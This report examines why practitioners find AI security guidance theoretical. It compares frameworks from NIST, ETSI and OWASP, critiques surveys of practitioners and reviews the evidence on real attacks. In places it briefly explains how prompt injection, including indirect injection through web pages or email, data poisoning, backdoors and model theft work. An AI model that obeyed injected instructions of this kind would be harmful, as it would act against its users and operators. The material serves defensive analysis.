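# The practical maturity of AI security guidance: why practitioners find it theoretical and what would make it usable

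## What AI security guidance consists of and who applies it

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the systems built on them from deliberate attack. Governments, standards bodies, non-profit organisations and vendors have published a lot of advice on it, especially since 2023. "Guidance" covers all of this advice, from short lists of principles to standards with numbered requirements. A recommendation is a single piece of advice within a guidance document, such as "Protect your training data". A control is a specific safeguard with an owner, a setting or procedure, and a way to check that it works. For example, a control on training data might say "Only the four members of the data team can write to the training folder, and the platform lead reviews that list every month".

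AI security guidance is applied by practitioners, meaning anyone whose job includes securing an AI system, such as security staff, machine-learning engineers and IT managers. Many of them call the guidance too theoretical or too early-stage to be of much use, a complaint that can mean at least six different things.

### What counts as AI security

People often confuse AI security with AI safety and AI for cyber defence. AI safety concerns whether a system behaves acceptably even when nobody is attacking it. AI for cyber defence uses AI to protect other systems.

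Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer. The shop has a safety or reliability problem if the model made the policy up, but a security problem if the customer hid an instruction in an order note to produce that promise. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define security as protection from unauthorised use, availability attacks and loss of integrity, along with accountability. They define safety as systems behaving ethically, reliably and in line with human values. They concede that researchers and policymakers use both terms inconsistently, and they argue for handling the two together because an attacker can use the same trick to get past a content filter and to steal proprietary data. The UK technology ministry (DSIT) set a narrower scope in *A call for views on the cyber security of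 AI*, its 2024 consultation on a draft code of practice, which covers cyber risks to AI but excludes safety and the cyber risks that AI creates for others.

Attacks and malfunctions are harder to tell apart during a live incident, when responders may not know at first which they face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore treats attacks together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

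Using AI for defence is easier to separate from AI security, though some documents combine the two. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, covers both the risks to AI systems and the opportunities to use AI for cybersecurity. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes two areas that don't concern protecting a company's own chatbot: "Defend", which includes threat detection and automated incident response, and "Thwart", which covers resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing messages.

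US government documents have become harder to search for because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Documents issued before the order keep their titles, according to the web page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project renamed in October. "SI security" in a NIST draft of November 2026 therefore means what "AI security" meant in August, and the new term does not indicate how capable a system is.

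### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the life cycle stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A threat model is a statement of who might attack a particular system, with what access and knowledge, and for what purpose. Threat models matter because an attack that is easy for an employee with access to the training data may be impossible for a member of the public who can only use a chat window.

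Some attacks begin before anyone uses the system. In data poisoning, the attacker puts malicious data into the training set so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor is a variant in which the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger chosen by the attacker. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something that other people will install, such as a model in a public repository or a software library. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, warns in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to document where their public training data came from, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their records.

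Other attacks target the finished system. Evasion means altering an input so that the model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed-limit signs. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. The attacker can type the instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page or email that the model will read later. These attacks can do more harm when the model drives an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. The index to the NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. An attacker can use it to stop a system working, corrupt its output or extract data from it.

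An attacker may also want the model or its training data. Model theft can mean breaking into the storage that holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or querying the model often enough to build a copy. Training data extraction means recovering information about the training set from the model's outputs. In a limited form called membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the set, but even that is a serious leak if the set consists of patients with one disease.

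Ordinary security failures still matter. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, an attacker with an administrator's password does not need to devise a series of queries.

### Who has to act

ETSI divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it and keep it running. Data custodians control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity. End-users use the system, and "affected entities" are people and technologies that it affects less directly. A company that builds a model and runs it in its own business is both developer and system operator.

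This division only partly settles who does what. ETSI marks eleven of the standard's thirteen principles as applying primarily to developers and system operators together, in some cases with data custodians as well. Only one, on documenting data, models and prompts, belongs to developers alone. The reader has to look in the individual provisions for tasks assigned to a single role. For example, developers must publish cryptographic hashes of model components so that recipients can check for tampering, and system operators must log what users and the system do. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell system operators, who must then tell end-users.

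How an organisation obtains its AI matters at least as much as its formal role. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), an industry non-profit's scheme for assessing a company's AI security programme, distinguishes three patterns: running a model on one's own infrastructure, using it through a cloud provider's managed service, and buying direct access or an AI feature inside another product. A hospital that buys a transcription feature usually cannot inspect the training data or secure the weights, but it can decide who uses the feature, what the feature connects to and what the contract requires of the supplier. The AISMM tags each objective with the patterns it applies to, so such a buyer can skip the rest, whereas much other guidance leaves readers to work out which parts apply to them.

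### Six kinds of guidance

It helps to sort the documents by what a reader can do with them, because their titles don't reliably show this. A company might, for example, want to connect an AI assistant to its employees' mailboxes.

From a set of principles, the company would learn to consider security from the design stage onwards, but not what to configure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart published the best-known set, the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. DSIT based the voluntary UK Code of Practice on these guidelines, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces EN 304 223 back to both.

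A risk-management framework organises decisions about who approves the assistant, how the company assesses the danger and how much of it the company will accept. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers security alongside fairness, privacy, transparency and other concerns. NIST meant the framework to suit any sector and any use, so it is unlikely to cover mailboxes. NIST is revising it, according to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The changes the White House ordered in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not defence against attack.

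The company can use a threat catalogue to look up what attackers do. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes top-ten lists of risks for applications built on language models and for agents. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques against AI systems along with mitigations. The NIST taxonomy, also a threat catalogue, gives each attack an identifier that other documents can cite (indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015).

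ISO/IEC 27090 is the international standard on threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) give its aim as providing information about the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an unofficial commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. It does not set requirements against which an auditor could certify anyone.

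The catalogues overlap and have gaps, most clearly on agents. In December 2025 Chang and colleagues judged that ATLAS did not cover systems with several agents and tools, and that OWASP and NIST covered them in part. They also gave Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven criteria, so the comparison is best read as a vendor's case for its product. But NIST's later work is consistent with their judgment on agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft successor to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a new index for them.

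A control catalogue is a list of safeguards to choose from. The Cloud Security Alliance offers its AI Controls Matrix as a comprehensive list for securing an AI deployment, with a questionnaire in which a supplier states which controls it has in place. NIST is instead developing control overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST plans overlays for five uses, and the one for single agents would fit the mailbox assistant well. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but as of 20 October 2026 the project page showed no complete draft of any overlay.

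An implementation guide accompanies a code or standard and gives steps and examples for meeting its provisions. ETSI's guide for EN 304 223 is TR 104 128. ETSI lists it among references that may help a reader but "are not required for conformance", so a company can meet the standard without using the guide.

An outsider can check a company's work against a certifiable standard and attest to the result. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the whole management of AI, including security. A certificate applies to the organisation's management system and does not prove that a given model resists attack. EN 304 223 deals more directly with the technology, and a separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance with it. Standards like this use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, the company with the mailbox assistant must give the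 assistant only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. Using independent security testers is recommended but not required.

| Kind | Document and publisher | Date | Intended reader | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Guidelines for secure AI system development, NCSC and partners | November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Voluntary; a listed reference in EN 304 223 |
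| Principles | UK Code of Practice, DSIT | January 2025 | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Voluntary; ETSI has built a standard on it |
| Risk-management framework | AI RMF 1.0, NIST | January 2023 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Voluntary; under revision |
| Threat catalogue | Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP | 2025 edition | Developers, application security engineers | Researchers still using the 2025 edition in August 2026 |
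| Threat catalogue | ATLAS, MITRE | Online, no single date | Security analysts and testers | Maintained as a living catalogue |
| Threat catalogue | AI 100-2e2025, Vassilev and colleagues for NIST | March 2025 | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Final; draft successor open for comment until 18 December 2026 |
| Threat catalogue | ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC | October 2026 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Published, first edition |
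| Control catalogue | AI Controls Matrix, Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | AI suppliers and organisations deploying AI | In use; the Alliance's May 2026 maturity model refers to its controls |
| Control catalogue | Control overlays for SP 800-53, NIST | Concept paper August 2025 | Users and developers of AI, by use case | Unfinished |
| Implementation guide | TR 104 128, ETSI | 2025 | Organisations applying EN 304 223 | Optional companion |
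| Certifiable standard | EN 304 223, ETSI | December 2025 | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Published; deadline for national adoption passed on 30 September 2026 |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC | 2023 | Organisations managing AI | In force; certification available |

### What "theoretical" can mean

Someone who expected controls and received principles will find the principles theoretical, however good they are. This mismatch may explain part of the discontent. The rest needs closer analysis, because "theoretical" can express five separate complaints about the advice, and "early-stage" adds a sixth.

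1. The advice is untested. A guide recommends a filter for malicious prompts, and nobody has tried the filter against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies in the neighbouring field of AI accountability, found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms and measured few.

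2. It is too abstract to act on. ETSI requires developers and system operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and the provision names neither a method nor a degree of resistance.

3. It assumes conditions the organisation lacks. The Cloud Security Alliance presupposes an established security programme to which a company can add AI, and a firm of ten people with no security staff has no such programme.

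4. It concerns attacks nobody has seen. Under EN 304 223 a threat model should address membership inference, which an IT manager at a housing association may know only from research papers. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on machine learning have worked under real-world conditions, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than a record of criminals doing it to housing associations.

5. Nobody can check compliance. ETSI asks for "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential, and two auditors could inspect the same server and disagree.

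6. The advice is a draft or will soon change. A team that organises its tests around NIST's 2025 taxonomy already has a successor draft to watch, and NIST still lists an update of its incident-response guidelines among areas for future work.

These complaints are largely independent. Prompt injection is a familiar attack, yet a defence against it may be untested. A rule that every supplier must sign a security questionnaire is concrete and easy to check but may do nothing to stop an attacker.

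The remedies can also conflict. Advice is less abstract when it names the product and the setting to change, but it then goes out of date when the vendor redesigns the product. "Grant only the permissions the function requires" will still apply after many redesigns, but somebody in each organisation has to work out which permissions those are. A publisher that makes its guidance more specific may therefore get more complaints that it is out of date, unless it also pays someone to keep it current.

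## What surveys show about practitioners' opinion of the guidance

Few surveys have asked practitioners for their opinion of AI security guidance. The harshest result is in Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (April 2026), where 82% of 1,625 IT and security leaders said they believed that most industry AI security advice is too theoretical to be useful. The polling firm Wakefield Research conducted the survey for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of Rubrik, which sells data-recovery software and tools for controlling AI agents.

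Responses to a UK government consultation in 2024 were less critical. Of the people and organisations that answered a question about one draft document, 45% thought it gave enough detail and 32% thought it did not. The results of the two exercises can both be accurate, because different people answered different questions. Neither exercise gives a reliable estimate of how many practitioners find the guidance theoretical, but the consultation is more informative about what they mean by that.

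### What the 82% refers to

The 82% appears in one sentence at the end of a chapter of survey results. Rubrik printed charts for six other items, but for this one it gave neither the question nor the answer scale. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 82% includes people who only somewhat agreed, or whether respondents could answer "don't know".

Rubrik also didn't name a document, so "industry" is open to interpretation. A security chief might agree with the statement because of vendors' white papers and still think well of NIST's taxonomy or OWASP's top-ten lists. "Too theoretical to be useful" also combines two judgments. Someone who finds the advice useless because it is out of date or would cost too much to follow may have agreed because the statement was the closest available option to a complaint.

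Rubrik's paraphrases are broader than the original claim. The executive summary describes the 82% as "rejecting current industry advice", but a company can find advice too theoretical and still follow it because a customer or auditor insists. In a later article for TechNode Global, Ananth Nag, who runs Rubrik's Asia-Pacific business, gave a figure of 80% for that region and left out the words "most industry", which turned the finding into one about AI security advice in general.

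The regional figure appears to come from the same survey as the global one, so it does not confirm it independently. The two-point difference between them also means little, because if a fifth of the respondents came from the region, random error alone could move the regional figure by more than four points in either direction.

Another item in the survey shows how a company's paraphrase of a question can change the reported result. According to Rubrik Zero Labs, 88% of respondents wanted an "undo" button for an agent's actions and none had one. Rubrik's press release said that 88% lack the ability to roll back an agent's actions without disrupting the system. This turns a figure for what respondents want into one for what they lack. It also implies that up to 12% already have this ability, while according to the report none do. Readers would need the questionnaire to tell which version is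 right.

### How far to trust the number

Random sampling error is the survey's smallest problem. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.82 and n = 1,625, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points. If Wakefield had drawn its respondents at random from all IT and security leaders, the true share would probably lie between 80% and 84%.

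Rubrik does not say how Wakefield found its respondents, when it questioned them, which countries they came from or how large their companies were. Wakefield had earlier questioned 1,625 people for Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of Data Security* in 2022 and the same number in February 2023, which suggests that it recruits until it fills a quota. The 2023 respondents were directors, vice-presidents and chief information or security officers at companies with at least 500 employees in ten countries, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Data Security*. If the 2026 survey had the same design, it left out small firms and included few of the people who configure systems themselves.

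*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, a survey of 1,540 people by Darktrace, another security company, discloses more about its methods. It gives the survey dates, the number of countries covered and a breakdown of respondents by role, and states that the survey ran online.

The breakdown by role matters because leaders and their staff can see the same work differently. In 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 57 leaders and 536 practitioners about security teams' own use of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Only one leader described AI as mission critical, compared with 11% of practitioners. The leaders' figures are rough because the sample was small, and the survey covered using AI for defence rather than securing AI. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat a poll of leaders as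 a poll of the people who apply the guidance.

Agreement bias may have raised the 82% further. People tend to agree with a statement that an interviewer reads to them, especially when they have no firm view. Rubrik's wording suggests that respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement.

If 30% of respondents would have agreed with any plausible statement, the other 70% supplied the remaining 52 points of agreement, so about 74% of them agreed on the merits. For that group to be evenly split, 64% of all respondents would have had to agree by reflex. Agreement bias alone therefore probably did not create the majority, but it could easily have added several points to it.

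Security leaders also readily agree with favourable statements. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that 98% of senior security leaders whose organisations had an AI cybersecurity governance framework agreed that it had proven essential for using AI responsibly. They were judging their own organisations' frameworks, so the result does not contradict Rubrik's. But if 98% endorse a favourable statement and 82% an unfavourable one, either percentage is weak evidence of how strongly people feel.

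Other answers in the Rubrik survey are hard to reconcile. 80% of respondents reported strong or complete oversight of the agents in their systems (23% reported complete oversight), yet 86% expected agents to outpace their company's security guardrails within a year, and 52% within six months. A manager could consistently believe that oversight is strong today and will soon fail. But Rubrik doubted that oversight was as strong as respondents reported, calling the figures "undoubtedly high", partly because employees can set up agents without telling anyone.

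Rubrik thus accepted respondents' opinion of a whole body of published advice without showing that they had read any of it, even though it distrusted what they said about their own systems. It also had a commercial reason to like the 82% figure, which it uses to introduce its own recommendations. The survey is still fair evidence that many security leaders are dissatisfied with what they consider industry advice, but it does not identify which advice they mean or what they think is wrong with it.

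### A consultation on a named text

The UK consultation avoided the worst of these problems by asking about a document that respondents could read. DSIT invited comments on its draft Code of Practice between 15 May and 9 August 2024, and published the results in *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). The consultation asked whether the actions in the draft gave enough detail to help improve the security of AI models and systems. Of 107 answers, 45% were "yes", 32% "no" and 23% "don't know".

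DSIT described the 45% as a majority, but it is one only after excluding people who answered "don't know", which raises the share to 58%. The large "don't know" group is informative because these people had chosen to respond to a consultation on AI security. Many had presumably not tried to apply the draft, which was only weeks old.

Even the 48 respondents who said yes and explained why asked most often for more detail in their written comments, such as sub-provisions and help with putting the Code into practice. The 28 who said no and explained why raised the same theme most often. Many of those who said yes may have meant that the draft was good enough to start from, but still wanted a second document to work with.

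DSIT did not say how many people raised that theme. It called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of the respondents to a question mentioned it, which means at least eight of 48 people. It also warned that many of its themes rest on similar comments from a fairly small number of respondents. "The most common request" may therefore have come from well under half of the respondents.

Most respondents supported the advice, even if they wanted more detail. Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the draft's twelve principles, and 80% backed the plan to turn the Code into an international standard. A smaller group found the provisions on testing too prescriptive, given that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Adding detail to every provision would have annoyed this group.

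These percentages do not describe practitioners in general, because the consultation covered only those who chose to respond. DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the remaining 39 or so individuals, 44%, or roughly 17 people, identified themselves mainly as cyber security or IT professionals. DSIT generally counted a trade association's reply as one response, the same as a single academic's, however many companies the association represented.

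The people who respond also differ from those who don't. A developer that expects customers to demand compliance has a reason to argue for loose wording, while a consultancy that sells compliance work may prefer more requirements. An IT manager who stopped reading the draft after two pages was unlikely to complete a form with 28 closed questions. The respondents were not a random sample, so the margin of about nine points that the sampling error formula would give for the 45% would be meaningless.

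A consultation is better at collecting reasons. The form set out each principle in full, so respondents could name the provision they objected to and explain why. Even one well-argued comment can identify an unclear provision, which another hundred people agreeing that advice is "too theoretical" would not do. However, DSIT has since revised the Code and published an implementation guide, so the 45% does not describe the version that companies use now.

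### Other surveys, and some that only look relevant

The closest thing to a follow-up is DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, Pye Tait Consulting questioned 50 companies that sell AI security services, nearly half of the 111 then identified in the UK. Of these, 92% knew of the Code and 86% knew of EN 304 223, the ETSI standard built on it. Before the interviewers mentioned either document, 50% named the Code as guidance they refer to when creating or selling services, and 48% named the standard.

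Respondents who knew the documents then rated how much they expected the documents to influence their own products, from 1 (no influence) to 10. The average was 6.1 and the most common score was 5. DSIT reports that most respondents, including a parallel sample of software security companies, gave middling scores and typically found the codes helpful or a solid foundation, but not transformative. Some said the high-level wording was not always specific enough to implement. Others were unsure whether the codes added anything to existing guidance or merely summarised it.

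This is the best available evidence that people who work with a named piece of AI security guidance find it useful, but it has limits. The respondents sell services that the Code may create demand for, and they know far more about the subject than most companies that have to secure an AI system. Influence is also different from usefulness, because an excellent document may change nothing at a firm that already does what it recommends.

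Ordinary businesses may have no informed opinion of the guidance. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research conducted telephone interviews early that year with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. When asked what security requirements or features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% said none and 33% were unsure. Of the respondents whose businesses had or intended to have security practices specifically for AI, 29% could not say what the practices were.

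Those answers are nearly three years old, and the public results include no question about the quality of guidance. But DSIT published the wording of its questions, the number of people who answered each one and the response rate (3% of the businesses called), and it warned that the results do not represent UK business as a whole. The uncertain answers also show why a poll on guidance should offer a "don't know" option, since without one it would record guesses from people who had never opened a guidance document.

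Most other surveys do not cover practitioners' opinion of the guidance. In a July press release, the SANS Institute (2026) complained that existing surveys measure AI adoption, incidents and governance policies. It was promoting a new survey by the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who later questioned more than 300 security professionals and published their questions and data. The main findings in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) concern controls and accountability.

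Zeltser found that respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made for AI security. Much of the specialist advice, including NIST's plan to adapt its general control catalogue, also starts from existing safeguards, so respondents could have made these choices whether they followed the advice or ignored it. The finding therefore doesn't show that they considered the advice useless.

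FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that two-thirds of practitioners in the SANS survey said "AI guidance" had steered them wrong in the past year. In context, the term appears to mean advice that AI tools gave to security teams, so the result has no bearing on advice about securing AI.

Researchers' assessments of individual documents provide detail that a survey question about "most industry advice" misses, although they are not opinion polls. *Securing AI Systems*, a 2025 guide to known attacks, praises OWASP's top-ten list for language-model applications as practical, clear and actionable. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers had reported in AI projects, describes the same list as covering "simulated/theoretical attack scenarios". The study also found that OWASP's recommendation to vet data and models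 before use can be hard to follow because outsiders often cannot see inside them.

Both assessments of the OWASP list can be right, since a recommendation can be easy to understand and hard to carry out. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing the security of generative AI, faults NIST's risk-management framework for deliberately avoiding prescribing what to do, MITRE's ATLAS for listing attackers' techniques without a procedure for assessing a system against them, and OWASP's list for identifying vulnerabilities without a method that covers the system's whole life cycle. All three papers present the researchers' own work, which gave them a reason to look for gaps, but the papers name the documents they criticize, so readers can check the claims.

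### Which complaints the data can tell apart

The surveys and the consultation give some direct evidence on two of the six meanings of "theoretical" or "early-stage" but very little on the other four.

| Complaint | What respondents said | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody asked | Nothing either way |
| Too abstract to act on | Consultation respondents wanted more detail on implementation; some UK security companies found the wording too general | The complaint is real and recurs, but its prevalence is unknown |
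| Assumes conditions the organisation lacks | Consultation respondents raised cost, capacity and skills | A separate problem from abstraction, of unknown prevalence |
| Concerns attacks nobody has seen | Nobody asked directly | Weak signs that practitioners take the attacks seriously |
| Nobody can check compliance | A few consultation respondents wanted a certification scheme | A hint at most |
| A draft, or will soon change | A few consultation respondents wanted regular updates; a few security companies mentioned fast-changing standards | Mixed, because some of them wanted more change |

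DSIT asked about abstraction and missing conditions separately, so the two can be distinguished. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question on costs, 62% expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them. Their comments often mentioned capacity and capability, and a few mentioned difficulty finding experts, but very few gave the figures DSIT had requested. A more detailed Code would not solve these problems and might make them worse. In the TechNode Global article, Nag, a Rubrik executive, also blames missing conditions, arguing that much guidance assumes a company knows where all its AI systems are. This is Nag's explanation of the regional figure, and the respondents are not reported to have given it themselves.

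The evidence on unseen attacks is indirect. Zeltser and Yu asked security professionals what worried them most. The most common answers were the credentials that agents act with and the prompts, retrieved content and memory that agents work from. Indirect prompt injection exploits this kind of content. Several respondents to the UK consultation also sent DSIT examples of real attacks through weaknesses in AI systems. These respondents seem to think the threat is real, though they may still doubt particular attacks, such as membership inference.

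Some respondents said the guidance repeats itself, a complaint that fits none of the six. A few people told DSIT that the number of its cyber security codes confused them or that they could not see how the AI Code fitted with other government publications. Some of the security companies questioned in 2026 could not tell whether the codes contained anything new. Someone who has read the same principle in four documents may well call them all theoretical, even if each is sound, and rewriting any one of them would not help that reader much.

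A better survey would name a document, ask whether the respondent had used it, and then ask which recommendation they last tried to apply and what stopped them. Someone who couldn't work out which permissions an AI assistant needs and someone whose organisation lets nobody change those permissions could both have agreed with Rubrik's statement, but only the first is complaining that the guidance is too abstract.

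## Checking the evidence behind a recommendation

The surveys did not ask practitioners whether AI security advice is untested, or whether it concerns attacks that never happen. Readers can check both for themselves, one recommendation at a time, by asking four questions:

1. Has anyone seen the attack outside a laboratory?
2. Has anyone tested the defence against an adaptive attacker?
3. Has anyone tested the defence in a deployed system?
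4. Does anyone know what the defence costs?

The answers feed into a rough calculation. A control is worth its cost if

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of the attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that expected loss that the control prevents, and c is the control's yearly cost. If a company expects a 5% chance of losing £200,000 and a control would halve the expected loss, the control is worth up to £5,000 a year. Real attacks are evidence about p, and tests of the defence are evidence about r. Few companies could put reliable numbers on either for an attack on AI, but the formula shows how much one missing answer can matter. If r is close to zero, the control is a waste of money however likely the attack is.

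### The evidence up to 2023

Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast reviewed the field for DSIT in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). They screened about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 documents: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and white papers, and 20 government documents.

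The academic papers reported many experiments, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. Sixty per cent presented white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and 25 per cent assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most dealt only with image recognition, because attacks on images are simple to generate. The reviewers found no evaluation of a defence in real-world use, although a few studies came closer by using realistic testbeds or simulators.

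Academics mostly ignored deployment and monitoring. Governments, standards bodies and industry white papers covered them more, but their advice rested on what the reviewers call non-empirical analysis, such as literature reviews, current events, expert panels and personal observation. Expert panels are often right, but a practitioner who asked how well a recommended control worked would usually have found no measurements, so it was fair to call the guidance of that period "theoretical".

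The reviewers could search only public sources, and they limited the academic search to leading English-language venues, which they say favour theory over advice on deployment. The review therefore shows only that little evidence was public. Companies may have tested defences on their own products without publishing the results.

The figure for white-box attacks also needs careful reading, because an attack that works only for someone who has the model's parameters is poor evidence that a stranger could attack a company's private model. White-box attacks are still a good way to test a defence, since one that survives them will usually survive a weaker attacker too. They are also realistic against models that anyone can download.

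### Whether outsiders have the access an attack needs

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, measured how far research assumptions differ from practice. They listed what each of the six attacks that researchers study most requires, such as changing the training data or seeing the model's outputs. Then they asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in one of their projects.

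| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through training data | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
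| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | The model's weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks fit some real systems, so none is purely academic. But white-box evasion, which dominates the literature, fits the systems of only about 11 of the 271 respondents, while evasion through queries alone fits those of more than a third. The denominators include people who skipped a question, so the percentages among those who answered would be somewhat higher.

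Attack papers also often assumed amounts of data and numbers of queries that few respondents reported. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents took a share in that range from public sources, and most took either none or a large share. Eight of eleven black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. The query mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because systems with no limit also allow a few hundred queries. Roughly a quarter of the systems would allow an attack that needs that many.

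The survey has two large gaps. It covers only the access respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. An attacker could, for example, poison public data before the company downloads it. The survey also recruited in mid-2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection or agents.

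The method will stay useful longer than the numbers. An IT manager can ask whether outsiders can change the training data, send inputs, see outputs or obtain the model's weights, and rule out some attacks in an afternoon. For example, a housing association whose model only its own staff can query faces little risk of membership inference by outsiders, though an employee could still attempt it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

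Much more evidence on real problems has appeared since 2023. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* draws on discussions among developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers trained a classifier that picked out 312,868 discussions about security, then read 753 of them and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

The most common problems were conflicts between files, frameworks and software libraries, which came up in more than a third of the discussions in the study. Developers also reported 85 cases of unsafe file loading, many involving pickle, a format whose files can run code when opened. According to the study, existing frameworks overlook both problems.

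Only the second, unsafe file loading, is clearly a gap in AI security guidance, because it gives an attacker a direct way to run code on the victim's computer. The researchers counted accidental failures as security issues, but a library conflict that crashes a program is usually a reliability problem with no attacker involved. It can still affect security if it stops a team from installing an update that fixes a known vulnerability.

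Problems with models and data made up about 16% of those the researchers recorded, and developers had few solutions for them. The study recorded 289 solutions for 339 problems with external tools and libraries, but only 33 for 164 problems with models and 6 for 77 problems with data. Developers may find guidance on protecting training data theoretical because hardly anyone is discussing a working fix.

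Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions cited an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That is a problem for anyone who uses such catalogues to judge which attacks matter. Lambros and Wilson, who lead OWASP's work on the Top 10 list, used them this way in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They compared a ranking of risks by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incident records. Language models sorted the records into OWASP's categories, and a statistical model corrected for the sorting errors.

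The two rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records, though the records were compatible with any rank from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest that successful attacks are rarer because companies defend against them.

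The choice of records may explain as much of prompt injection's low rank. About 95% of the records came from vulnerability databases, which list flaws in particular software whether or not anyone has exploited them. Prompt injection often exploits a general weakness of language models, so there may be no faulty version to list or patch to issue. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that the experts overrate prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 list, published in August, gives the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and keeps prompt injection at the top.

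General databases of AI incidents have a different problem, which is that their totals don't show how many incidents were attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but the database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system.

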